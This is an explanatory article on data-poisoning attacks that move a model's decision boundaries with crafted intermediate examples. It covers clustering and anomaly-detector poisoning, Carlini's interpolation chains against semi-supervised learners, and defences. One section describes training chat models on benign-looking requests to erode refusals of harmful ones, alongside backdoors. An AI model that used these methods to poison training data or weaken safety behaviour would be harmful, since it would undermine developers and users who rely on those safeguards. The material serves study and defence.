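# Shifting a model's concept boundaries with crafted intermediate training examples

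## What does it mean to move a concept's boundary with training examples?

Data poisoning means changing what a machine-learning model learns by adding or altering training examples. A *poison example* is a training example crafted or chosen for this purpose. According to the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, the earliest known attack dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Both made the whole model worse. Later, narrower attacks shift a single boundary, such as the one between dogs and fish or between the requests a chatbot answers and those it declines, while leaving general performance largely unchanged. The attacker does this by placing examples between the two sides. Often each example has the label an honest annotator would give it, which researchers call *clean-label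 poisoning*.

### Features, boundaries and concepts

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. In a neural network that classifies images, most of the layers turn the image, a long list of pixel values, into a shorter list of numbers called its features. The last layer uses those features to compute a score for each label, and the network picks the label with the highest score. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) write the features of an image x as h(x) and the score for each label as w·h(x) + b, where the weights w and the offset b are set by training. *Feature space* is the space that contains h(x), usually the activations of the last hidden layer, and similar inputs are close together in it. The *decision boundary* between two labels is the surface where their scores are equal.

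Training can change either stage. In *transfer learning*, someone keeps most or all of a trained network's h fixed and retrains only the last layer, or a small part of the network, on new data. In *end-to-end training*, every layer can change, so both the boundary and the examples may move.

The region on one side of the boundary acts partly like a concept of a dog, because it extends the label from known cases to the cases between them. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts occupy convex regions of a mental space, meaning that if two points belong to a concept, so does every point on the straight line between them. Sorting things by their closeness to a prototype produces convex regions. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) explain that a network's regions in the last layer are always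 convex because the scores there are linear. They also measured approximate convexity in earlier layers, in models of images, sound, human movement and text. A poisoner can exploit convexity, because once the last layer classifies a stray point as a dog, it also classifies every point between that one and the other dogs as a dog.

But the region depends on the labels the model gives, which Tětková and colleagues distinguish from the true classes. A model can also retain a distinction that it has stopped acting on. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to the internal activations of aligned chat models to separate harmful from harmless requests. They froze the probe and applied it to 138 versions of eight such models after further training on ordinary, harmless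 data. One version complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, yet the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the last piece of text in the request. The signal had weakened instead at the point just before the answer begins.

A probe shows what someone can read from a model's activations, which may differ from what the model uses, and the separation did shrink somewhat on requests from unfamiliar sources. Still, the result is a good reason to claim only that moving a concept's boundary moves the line at which the model's behavior changes. Refusal rates and error rates cannot show whether anything deeper has changed.

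### A worked example

Suppose h turns every input into a single number. Ten training examples of class A lie at 0, and all the examples of class B lie at 10. The learner uses a nearest-mean rule, which averages the positions of each class and gives a new input the label of the closer average. The boundary is at 5, so the learner labels an input at 5.5 as B.

Now an attacker adds five examples at position 6, each labelled A. The mean of A becomes (10 × 0 + 5 × 6) / 15 = 2, so the boundary moves to 6, the midpoint between 2 and 10, and the model classifies the input at 5.5 as A. The attacker did not change that input or any example of B. The input at 5.5 is called the *target*, the input the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The number of examples the attacker may add is the *poison budget*, which papers give as a count or as a share of the training set.

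The attacker needed only three of the five added examples. With k added examples, the mean of A is 6k / (10 + k), and the boundary passes 5.5 once that mean exceeds 1, which first happens at k = 3. If class A had a thousand examples at 0 instead of ten, the same shift would take 201. Under this rule, the number of added examples needed grows with the size of the class, so their share of the class is a more useful measure than their count. Adding more examples at 6 can never move A's mean beyond 6 or the boundary beyond 8.

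A nearest-neighbour rule instead gives a new input the label of the single closest training example. One example at 6 therefore moves the boundary to 8, whether there are ten examples at 0 or ten million. The number of poison examples an attack needs depends on the learner as much as on the concept.

A real network resembles both rules. Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept training them after they had stopped making errors on their training data. In that late phase, the networks' decisions converged on the nearest-mean rule. Yet the networks also fit nearly every training example, as a nearest-neighbour rule does. A nearest-mean rule need not do this; in the example above, it leaves the five added points exactly on the boundary. A network can follow the nearest-mean rule and still fit its training examples because h is flexible, so training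 can move a stray example towards the mean of its class.

The nearest-mean pattern also depends on conditions, and *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists two that matter: inputs with nearly identical features should share a class, and training should continue past zero error. A poison example labeled A among the Bs deliberately breaks the first condition. Ordinary text breaks it too, since the same opening words can continue in many ways. So neither toy rule predicts how many examples a network will need, and that number has to be found by experiment.

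The toy case also holds the positions fixed, which suits transfer learning with a frozen h. In end-to-end training, the network may instead move an example at 6 back towards 0 and leave the boundary where it was. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) observed this with a single poison image in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*.

### How an honest label can end up at position 6

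An attacker who controls the labels need only add the target itself to the training data with the wrong label and let the network memorise it, as Shafahi and colleagues note. Surveys such as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) call this dirty-label poisoning, and a person who reviews the data has a fair chance of spotting it. It is harder to see how an example can lie on B's side of the boundary and still deserve the label A.

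The annotator labels the picture without seeing h. Position 6 describes the image's features, which may not match its appearance. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated images and adjusted the first until its features nearly matched those of the second, though it still looked almost the same as before. They describe such pairs as straightforward to find in standard networks. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues had earlier done much the same under a strict limit on how far any pixel could change. An annotator shown the adjusted image would correctly label it A, even though the network places it at 6.

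This gap comes from how people usually train networks, and it can narrow. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the exercise on networks trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs, and could not get close to the second image's features while staying close to the first image's pixels. An attacker can also look for honest examples at 6 instead of crafting them, because some genuine members of A are odd.

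### Three kinds of intermediate example

"Between two concepts" can mean several things, and the published attacks use at least three of them.

A *bridge example* is an added example that lies between two groups and helps the learner join them or carry a label across. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, mixes one image into another in growing proportions, so that the mixtures visibly lie between the two. Carlini adds them without labels to the training data of a learner that guesses labels as it trains and can pass a guess from one mixture to the next. On the number line, the mixtures would be points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the target. Earlier attacks on clustering programs, which sort data into groups without labels, used similar points to merge two groups.

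A *feature collision* is a training example that looks like one class but has nearly the same internal features as a target from another. To make one, the attacker slightly changes a *base example*, an ordinary member of the class whose label the target is meant to receive.

The third kind, which belongs to language models and involves no hidden pixels, is a harmless request that the model treats as harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes these prompts as a dangerous surface cue joined to a context that makes the innocent reading clear. The answer paired with each request in the training data serves as its label, and an ordinary helpful answer is the correct one. The attacker hopes to shift the *refusal boundary*, the division between the requests a model answers and those it declines. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang,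 Hu and colleagues (2026) report that training on such pairs can also weaken refusals of requests that are actually harmful.

Evidence about one of these methods does not automatically apply to the others, because each depends on different conditions. The blends in Carlini's attack work only if the model trains on its own guesses, and collisions work only if the feature function stays fixed or nearly fixed. The harmless request works only if the model already refuses too much.

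### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

In all these cases the attacker controls only some of the training data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reserve the name data poisoning for this and use model poisoning for attacks on the training procedure itself. An attacker can add data without a break-in. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, mention images left on the web for scrapers to collect, malicious insiders, and services that accept contributions from anyone. Shafahi and colleagues imagine a retailer who wants a rival's message to land in the spam folder and can add to the filter's training set just by emailing people inside the organisation. In such cases the attacker picks the example but someone else labels it. NIST calls this restriction a label limit and gives the example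 of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software labels it.

Attackers' knowledge varies much more. At one extreme, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an adversary who knows the training data, the architecture and every parameter value at each training step. NIST calls full knowledge white-box. Hardly anyone outside the developer has it, but a defence that withstands such an adversary also withstands weaker ones. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing about the model and can at most send it queries. Most work on intermediate examples falls in between, which NIST calls gray-box. Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the victim's training data, which is plausible when many people build on the same public network. Carlini's attacker knows the type of network,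 the training algorithm and part of the labelled data. Huang and colleagues craft their poison images on substitute networks and test them on victim models whose architecture and training settings the attacker does not know.

The aims differ in how much of feature space has to change hands:

- One input. The attacker wants the model to mislabel the point at 5.5 and does not care about the rest. NIST calls this targeted poisoning.
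- A *subpopulation*, meaning a natural group of inputs within a class, such as one breed of dog. NIST reports that the number of poison examples grows in proportion to the size of the group.
- A whole concept. Fendley and colleagues separate attacks that select text by a keyword from those that select it by meaning, for instance everything that discusses political issues.
- A *backdoor*, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. In its usual form the attacker must also be able to put the trigger into inputs after training.
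- General damage. Carlini cites an attack that altered 1% of a spam filter's training data and brought its accuracy down to chance. Such attacks tend to give themselves away, because the developer's ordinary accuracy checks pick them up.

Comparing results across these aims takes some caution because studies count success differently. The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the trained model behaves as the attacker wanted. Huang and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the target receives the exact label the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues send harmful requests to the retrained model and count every answer without a refusal phrase, so a rambling or useless reply can count as a success.

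## How were simpler learners led across a gap in small steps?

Some older learners, unlike neural networks, are simple enough that one can calculate how many poison examples an attack needs. Researchers first studied crossing a gap in small steps on two kinds of these learners: clustering programs, and programs that learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything else.

### Bridging two clusters

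Single-linkage clustering starts with every data point in its own group. It then keeps merging the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other, until all remaining groups are further apart than some cutoff. Two groups therefore end up together whenever a chain of points connects them without a gap larger than the cutoff.

Suppose a hundred points lie at 0, another hundred lie at 10, and the cutoff is 3. The program finds two groups. With three bridge examples added at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, it finds one. Bridging a gap of length g takes k points, where k is the smallest whole number for which g / (k + 1) is no larger than the cutoff. As with the nearest-neighbour rule, this number does not depend on the sizes of the two groups.

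Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, credit this attack to Dutrisac and Skillicorn, who also noticed that an attacker can hide points by placing them close to the border of an existing group. Biggio and colleagues turned the idea into an optimisation problem in which the attacker can add a fixed number of points and places them to change the grouping of the original data as much as possible. One of their measures counts the pairs of original points that are in the same group before the attack and in different groups after it, or the reverse. By that measure, the three bridge examples above change 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs.

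The worst-case analysis assumes the attacker has full knowledge, including the rule by which the analyst decides when to stop merging. If the analyst asked for exactly two groups instead of fixing a cutoff, the program would have to leave one of the 2.5-wide gaps open, and the two hundreds would stay apart. The attacker could get round this by adding one more point, far from everything else, to serve as the second group.

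Biggio and colleagues tested their attacks on collections of malware and of handwritten digits, and concluded that adding a relatively small percentage of points can spoil the whole clustering. The malware case is more worrying because anyone can send a file to a honeypot, a machine that security companies leave vulnerable on purpose to collect samples. Some companies then cluster these samples to write antivirus signatures automatically. A bridge file does not have to work as malware, so its author can design it freely. Someone hiding a real malicious program inside an existing group has less freedom, because the program must still run after the changes.

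This attack only joins groups, since there are no labels for the chain to carry.

### Dragging an average

The other simple learner resembles the nearest-mean rule. It averages n examples of normal activity, accepts any new input within a distance r of that average, and raises an alarm for anything further away. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the analysis of this detector to work by Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006 on email viruses and network intrusions. Normal activity changes over time, so the detector has to retrain, and it retrains on whatever it has accepted.

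Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept an input at distance 3r from the average, where r is the radius of the accepted region. If the attacker submits that input directly, the detector rejects it and does not learn from it. But the attacker can submit a harmless point just inside the edge of the accepted region, on the straight line from the average to the target. The detector accepts the point, and the average and the accepted region both move slightly towards the target. The next point can then lie slightly further out. Once the average has moved by 2r, the accepted region includes the target.

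The small steps are essential. If the attacker submitted every point before the detector retrained, all of them would have to lie within r of the original average, and the average would move by less than r however many points there were. The same limit applies to each round of retraining, so a shift of 2r takes at least three rounds.

The number of points depends on what happens to the old data. Suppose the detector keeps everything and retrains after each insertion. The first point makes n + 1 in all and moves the average by r / (n + 1), the second moves it by r / (n + 2), and so on. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) prove that points at the edge are the attacker's best choice and that i of them move the average by at most

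D ≤ r · ln(1 + i / n).

To shift the average by D, the attacker must insert at least n(e^(D/r) − 1) points. For n = 100 and D = 2r, that is 639. Adding up the fractions exactly gives 643, so the bound is close. The number grows exponentially with D because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average, so each new point moves it less.

If the detector keeps only n points and each new point replaces a random old one, the replaced point lies at the current mean on average, so each insertion is expected to move the mean by the full r / n. A shift of D then takes about nD / r insertions, which is 200 in the example. Kloft and Laskov obtain this figure exactly for a detector that stores only the average and its weight, and in expectation for random replacement.

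| Shift of the average | Insertions if old points stay (at least) | Insertions if each replaces an old point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2r | 23 | 20 |
| r | 172 | 100 |
| 2r | 639 | 200 |
| 3r | 1,909 | 300 |

*All rows assume 100 original points.*

Nelson and Joseph had analysed a detector that keeps every data point, and their result looked reassuring. Kloft and Laskov call the result "not quite useful" in practice, because such a detector adapts poorly when normal activity changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining. They also tested a rule that drops the stored point nearest to the new one, which might be expected to preserve the variety of the old data. In simulations with 100 points, the average still moved in proportion to the number of insertions. It moved faster as the number of features grew, and in high dimensions this rule did worse than random replacement.

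The derivation also holds when the positions are features computed from the raw input. But the attacker then has to find a real input whose features put it at the required position, and such an input may not exist.

### Boiling the frog

Network operators retrain their detectors on recent traffic for this reason. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) attacked one such detector, designed for an internet provider's backbone. The detector records the volume of traffic on each link every five minutes, then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which those volumes vary most. It treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when the remaining variation is too large.

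The attacker in this study plans to flood a victim with traffic that enters the network at one point and leaves at another. Before the flood, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route. The chaff makes traffic on that route appear to vary a lot naturally, so the later flood looks more like ordinary variation. This attack changes the direction of the normal region, whereas the previous attack moved its centre.

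Rubinstein and colleagues used traffic records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 access points and 144 routes. They trained the detector on one week in August 2004 and simulated floods in the next, on every route in each of 2,016 time slots. An attack succeeded if the flood raised no alarm. According to Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), the group picked these two weeks because the detector missed the fewest floods in them. Without poisoning, it missed 3.67%.

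After one week of chaff that raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, an attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry evaded detection 28% of the time. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, evaded it 38% of the time. Hardly any attacker could know that much, but the group included this case to find the limits of the method.

But a sudden 10% rise may attract attention, so the group also tested a slower version, which they named Boiling Frog after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up gradually. Each week, the detector retrains on the previous week's traffic, excluding whatever it flagged. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Enough of the first week's chaff gets through to tilt the model slightly, so it accepts more of the second week's chaff.

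The attacker's success rate reached 50% after three weeks when the chaff raised traffic by 5% a week, and passed 70% when it raised traffic by 15% a week. The weekly filter did little to stop this, discarding only about 5% of the chaff each week at growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. At 15% growth it discarded much more at first, but the share fell to the same low level after about a month, because by then the detector had learned from enough chaff to accept the rest.

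It is less clear how much going slowly reduces the chaff an attacker needs. An attack within a single week needed a rise of roughly 18% to reach 50% evasion. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, which is not much lower. However, the average over the three weeks is only about 10%, and no single week stands out. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes the slow attack as needing significantly less chaff in exchange for a moderately longer campaign.

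The comparison is also loose because the two results come from different data. The single-week attacks used real traffic, while the slow ones used synthetic traffic fitted to one real week. The real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic is the easy case for a detector, so a failure there counts strongly against it. That seems right about the mechanism, but the figure of 50% in three weeks comes from a simulated network. On a real one, the attacker would also have to cope with traffic that shifts for other reasons.

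Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that letting the detector treat more directions as normal does not help. Measuring variation with medians did help, because a few extreme values hardly change a median. In Nelson's tests, 10% chaff badly damaged the original detector but only slightly affected the median-based one.

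### When the same filter makes an attack fast, slow or impossible

Both kinds of detector learn only from inputs they have accepted. In the calculations for the average, the attacker supplied every new point, but honest data normally keeps arriving too and pulls the average back.

Kloft and Laskov add this to the version of the detector that replaces old data. Let a share ν of the new training points come from the attacker. On average, each arrival pushes the mean towards the target by νr / n. The honest arrivals centre on the original mean, so once the average has moved by D they pull it back by (1 − ν)D / n. The two cancel out when

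D = r · ν / (1 − ν),

and the average settles there, however long the attacker continues. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift it by about 0.05r, and one who supplies half can shift it by r. The shift of 2r that took 200 insertions is out of reach for anyone who supplies less than two thirds of the data.

The same reasoning would apply to a face-recognition login that averages each accepted photo into a stored template of the user. If the template averaged the last ten accepted photos, an attacker whose face lay 3r away could in principle take it over with about 20 intermediate images, as long as the owner never logged in. An attacker who supplied only a third of the accepted photos could not move the template by more than half a radius on average. These figures assume an idealised template, and the attacker would still have to produce images whose features fell in the right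 places.

Kloft and Laskov ran into that last problem when they tested their theory on web traffic. They recorded ten days of requests at a German research institute and took 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. Their detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contain. Many points in that feature space correspond to no valid request, so they approximated the ones they wanted by joining pieces of ordinary requests. This made the attack roughly half as fast as the theoretical rate for a detector that drops the average. Even so, when the detector used the rule that drops the nearest old point, an attacker with full control of the incoming data had to overwrite only 2% to 35% of the 250 training points to get an exploit accepted.

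The exploits were easy to reach because they were close. In a test with 1,000 training points, they lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. At such distances it hardly matters whether the detector discards old points. The furthest exploit would take 179 insertions with replacement and about 196 without, so it is too close for the exponential growth in insertions that made the older result reassuring to matter. The attacker's share of the traffic matters much more. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the 20 exploits required shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. They consider this a serious obstacle on a busy website, where such a share means a great deal of traffic. On a quiet website, the attacker would presumably need to send much less.

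The cap on the shift assumes that the detector accepts all honest data. In reality, it rejects some honest requests as the accepted region drifts. Those requests no longer pull the average back, so the drift speeds up. Each rejection is also a false alarm, which the operator can monitor. Kloft and Laskov propose that the detector stop learning from new data once the false-alarm rate passes a threshold, and found 0.5% workable on their traffic. With that rule, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift the average by at most 0.058r, compared with 0.053r in the idealised case. The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate before new data enters the average, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back first, for instance for 24 hours.

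With the radius fixed, success with the furthest exploit depends heavily on the attacker's share of the traffic. With 1,000 training points and no honest traffic, the attacker needs 179 insertions. If the attacker supplies 16% of the traffic, Kloft and Laskov's formula gives about 3,300 arrivals before the exploit is accepted, about 535 of them from the attacker. At 14%, the average stops short of the required distance. The attack also succeeded at 16% and stalled at 14% in their simulations.

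## Can unlabelled examples carry a label from one class to another?

A semi-supervised learner, unlike a clustering program, uses labels, and a chain of bridge examples can carry a label from one class to another. It trains on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one, which developers often scrape from the internet. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) reports that the FixMatch algorithm reaches 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 40 labelled pictures and about 50,000 unlabelled ones. The method saves labour because nobody has to review the 50,000, but this also lets an attacker add pictures with little risk that anyone will notice. Carlini did this in the most direct test so far of bridge examples in neural networks.

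### How a model labels its own training data

Label propagation is an older way to extend a small set of labels to unlabelled examples, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) still uses it. The method treats examples as nodes in a graph and spreads labels from each labelled node to its neighbours.

FixMatch uses the model's own predictions instead of a graph. For each unlabelled picture, the current model computes a probability for every class. If the highest probability is above a set threshold, FixMatch takes that class as a provisional label, or *pseudo-label*, and trains on the picture as if a person had labelled it. UDA, a similar algorithm, sets the threshold at 95%. MixMatch increases the probability of the most likely class, which has much the same effect.

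FixMatch also guesses the label from a lightly altered copy of the picture, then trains the model to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. This spreads the label to similar pictures. Some of those then pass the threshold, and the label spreads further.

All this works well as long as similar pictures belong to the same class. The algorithm has no way to check that they do.

### The chain, step by step

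Suppose an attacker wants the model to label one particular picture of a frog, x\*, as a bird. The attacker picks a picture of a bird, x', from the labelled data and blends the two:

x(a) = (1 − a)x' + a x\*, for values of a from 0 to 1.

Each pixel of the blend is a weighted average. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the bird and 100 in the frog, it has 175 in the blend at a = 0.25. The attacker adds a series of these blends, ending with the frog itself, to the unlabelled data.

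If the attacker added only the frog, the model would most likely classify it correctly. With the chain in place, the model first learns the bird at a = 0, because that picture has a label. It soon becomes confident about the nearest blend too, because the two pictures are almost identical. Once its confidence passes the threshold, the model trains on that blend as a bird, which makes it more confident that the next one is a bird. If the process continues to a = 1, the model labels the frog "bird".

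Carlini checked this by recording the model's predictions for the blends throughout a training run. At the start, the model assigned the attacker's label a probability of about 10% for every blend, which is chance level for ten classes. After ten passes through the data, it classified the source picture correctly. It next gave the attacker's label to the blend a quarter of the way to the target, and it gave that label to the target itself after about 80 passes. This order is good evidence for the mechanism, because a model that simply memorised stray pictures would not be expected to learn them in sequence.

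The attack works only because nobody is asked to label the blends. An honest annotator could not label most of them, since a picture that is half bird and half frog has no correct class.

### Success rates

Carlini ran eight attempts in each setting, each with a randomly chosen target and desired label, and counted a success only if the model gave the target that exact label. The tests covered FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as well as FixMatch and MixMatch on STL-10, whose unlabelled pictures come from a slightly different source than its labelled ones. The models' general accuracy did not fall.

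| Dataset | Blends at 0.1% | Success at 0.1% | Success at 0.2% | Success at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 50 | 17 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| SVHN | about 600 | 16 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| STL-10 | about 100 | 10 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| All | | 43 of 64 (67%) | 52 of 64 (81%) | 58 of 64 (91%) |

*Results from Carlini, pooled over the training algorithms. Percentages in the headings are shares of the unlabelled data.*

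Carlini made only eight attempts per setting, so the success rate for each setting is imprecise. Seven successes out of eight, the result for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 at 0.1%, is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to over 99%. The totals are more reliable, although the 64 attempts are not independent because Carlini reused the same pictures across settings. The samples are small because a single FixMatch run took 20 hours of GPU time on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10.

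The number of blends needed may grow with the size of the dataset, unlike the number needed to bridge two clusters. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker added about 3,000 blends to SVHN and 250 to CIFAR-10, yet the attack succeeded more often on CIFAR-10, possibly because a learner with a fixed number of training steps sees each picture less often in a larger dataset. Consistent with this explanation, Carlini found that adding the same blend twice worked better than adding it once. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

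### Why spacing matters

The attacker must also decide where along the path to put the blends. Using FixMatch on CIFAR-10, Carlini compared eleven density functions, which set how often each value of a appears. Five of them show the pattern.

| Density at a | Expected blends in first tenth of path | Expected blends in last tenth | Success at 0.1% | Success at 0.2% | Success at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
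| 1.5 − a | 7.3 | 2.8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 − a | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 (even) | 5 | 5 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| a | 0.5 | 9.5 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| (1 − a)² | 13.6 | 0.05 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

*Expected numbers are for 50 blends, which is 0.1% of CIFAR-10.*

With the density (1 − a)², most blends lie near the source and almost none near the target. If the attacker draws 50, the one closest to the target is on average about a quarter of the path away from it, compared with 4% for the density 1.5 − a. With (1 − a)², Carlini saw the label spread to about a = 0.9 and stop. With the density a, the label usually stopped near the source, but whenever it got past a = 0.25 it reached the target.

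The densities 1 − a and a are mirror images, so they leave equally large gaps at opposite ends, but 1 − a succeeded in 21 of 24 attempts and a in only 13. A gap near the source seems to do more harm, perhaps because the label has to be established before the model predicts other labels for the blends. At 0.5%, the choice of density matters much less because even a poor one leaves few large gaps.

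Carlini used 1.5 − a in the other experiments because it did best here. Luck probably helped it come out best of eleven options with eight attempts each, so the 7 of 8 result for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 may be a little high.

Attempts to calculate the best spacing failed, because the effect of one blend depends on which others are present. When Carlini started from 500 blends and removed them one at a time, the search got stuck on chains that needed more blends than even spacing did. Running several paths from different source pictures to the same target was always worse than using all the blends on one path. Some chains also failed to carry the label for no known reason. The model's guesses stop changing past a certain point in training, and a label that hasn't reached the target by then never will.

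### Which models and pictures were vulnerable

More accurate algorithms were easier to poison. On CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and 0.2% poisoned data, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely worked against four older algorithms, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Carlini attributes this to better algorithms extracting more from unlabelled data, including the attacker's. If so, the problem will get worse as training methods improve.

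To test this, Carlini made the three newer algorithms less accurate by using a smaller model and training it for less time, and the attack succeeded less often. However, shorter training also gives the label less time to spread, which could lower the success rate regardless of accuracy, so the test does not show whether the lower accuracy was responsible.

More labelled data often made the attack less successful, since the model had less to infer. When the number of labels on CIFAR-10 rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks at 0.1% poisoning fell from 5 to 1 out of 8 for MixMatch and from 5 to 2 for UDA, but stayed at 7 for FixMatch. On SVHN, extra labels made little difference to any of the three.

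The largest experiment paired 40 source pictures with 40 targets and trained a separate FixMatch model for each of the 1,600 pairs. To reduce the computation, Carlini halved the unlabelled data and cut the training to a quarter, and only 51% of the attacks succeeded. The target's true class made little difference, but attacks succeeded 85% of the time when the desired label was "bird" or "cat" and 25% when it was "horse". The four horse pictures may have been poor sources, since each class had only four and some sources worked on nearly every target while others worked on almost none. The result is therefore weak evidence that the concept of a horse is hard to extend.

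Carlini had no explanation for this variation and could find good sources only by trial and error. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made some progress on targets in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, where they found that information from a clean model can predict which targets will be easy or hard to poison. They argue that averages over random targets hide how weak an attack is against the hardest ones, and Carlini's 67% is such an average.

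### Attackers with less knowledge or better disguises

The basic attack needs a picture from the victim's labelled data. Without one, the attacker can start the chain from any picture of a bird, but the model may not yet be confident that it is a bird. Carlini found that both ends of such a chain did get the same label, but it was often neither "bird" nor "frog". A blend in the middle had by chance passed the confidence threshold as a third class, and its label spread in both directions.

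Adding chains that linked the source to several other pictures made the model more likely to label the source correctly. Even so, only 24 of 48 attacks produced the desired label at 1% poison, ten times the smallest amount used in the main tests. All 48 made the model mislabel the target in some way. An attacker who only wants the model to stop labelling a frog as a frog therefore needs to know much less than one who wants it labelled as a bird.

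Blended pictures also look odd, so a reviewer could discard them without knowing the right label. Carlini therefore used a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, and interpolated between the lists for the two images instead of between their pixels. The resulting pictures look more natural, and the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, again with 1% poison.

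Knowing the model's starting point makes the attack easier. If the victim continues training a network that the attacker also has, the attacker can look for a picture very close to the target that the network already labels as a bird. The chain then has only a short distance to cover. This worked in 8 of 10 attempts with 0.1% poison.

### Two ways to find the chain

The first of Carlini's two defences examines the images. Pixel blends lie on a straight line between two images, so a program can search for sets of three images in a line. This search took less than ten minutes. To catch other kinds of chain, the defender can cluster the unlabelled data by similarity and remove the largest cluster, because a chain is a dense string of near-copies that ends up in one cluster. This depends on a good measure of similarity, and Carlini expects small shifts or color changes to defeat one based on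 pixels.

The second defence watches the training. An ordinary picture gets its pseudo-label under the influence of many others, whereas a blend mostly follows its neighbours in the chain. Carlini recorded how the model's prediction for each picture changed from one pass to the next. Write Δₖ(u) for the change in the prediction for picture u after pass k. The score for a pair of pictures is then roughly

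Σₖ ‖Δₖ(u) − Δₖ₊₁(v)‖²,

which is small when v repeats u's changes one pass later. Each picture's final score is its average over the five pictures with which it scores lowest.

In a typical run on CIFAR-10, ordinary pictures averaged 0.02 and every blend scored below 0.0002. The method separated the two groups perfectly in every successful attack Carlini examined. When an attack failed, the method still found all the blends but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary pictures, and losing those did not measurably reduce accuracy. The ordinary pictures closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, which makes sense because they also move together. The defender has to train twice, once to find the blends and once without them. The attacks tested were not designed to evade the method, and Carlini expects later attacks will get past it.

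### The same mechanism in honest use

Researchers also build chains of this kind on purpose. In *gradual domain adaptation*, a model has labels for old data and must work on newer data that has drifted. Suppose class A lies at 0 and class B at 10, with the boundary at 5, and the classes then drift to 8 and 18. The old boundary now puts both classes in B. But if the model also has unlabelled data from halfway through the drift, at 4 and 14, the old boundary labels those points correctly. Retraining on those labels moves the boundary to 9, which correctly separates the points at 8 and 18.

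Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested the idea on a model that classified American high-school portraits by gender. They gave it labels only for portraits from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Its accuracy was 75% without adaptation, 77% when it trained on its own predictions for the newest portraits, and 84% when it trained on its predictions for the years in between, moving gradually forward in time. On handwritten digits that rotated gradually by up to 60 degrees, using the intermediate steps raised accuracy from 33% to 88%.

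A chain of unlabelled examples also fails to carry labels reliably across large gaps. Kumar and colleagues replaced the partly rotated digits with mixtures of upright and fully rotated ones, slowly increasing the share of rotated digits. Each mixture resembled the next, but no individual digit was partly rotated, and accuracy was only 33.5%. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a single intermediate rotation, and results were best with one near the midpoint and worst with none. Its method reaches 97% accuracy on the rotated digits and 88% on the portraits, so non-malicious uses of such chains have kept improving.

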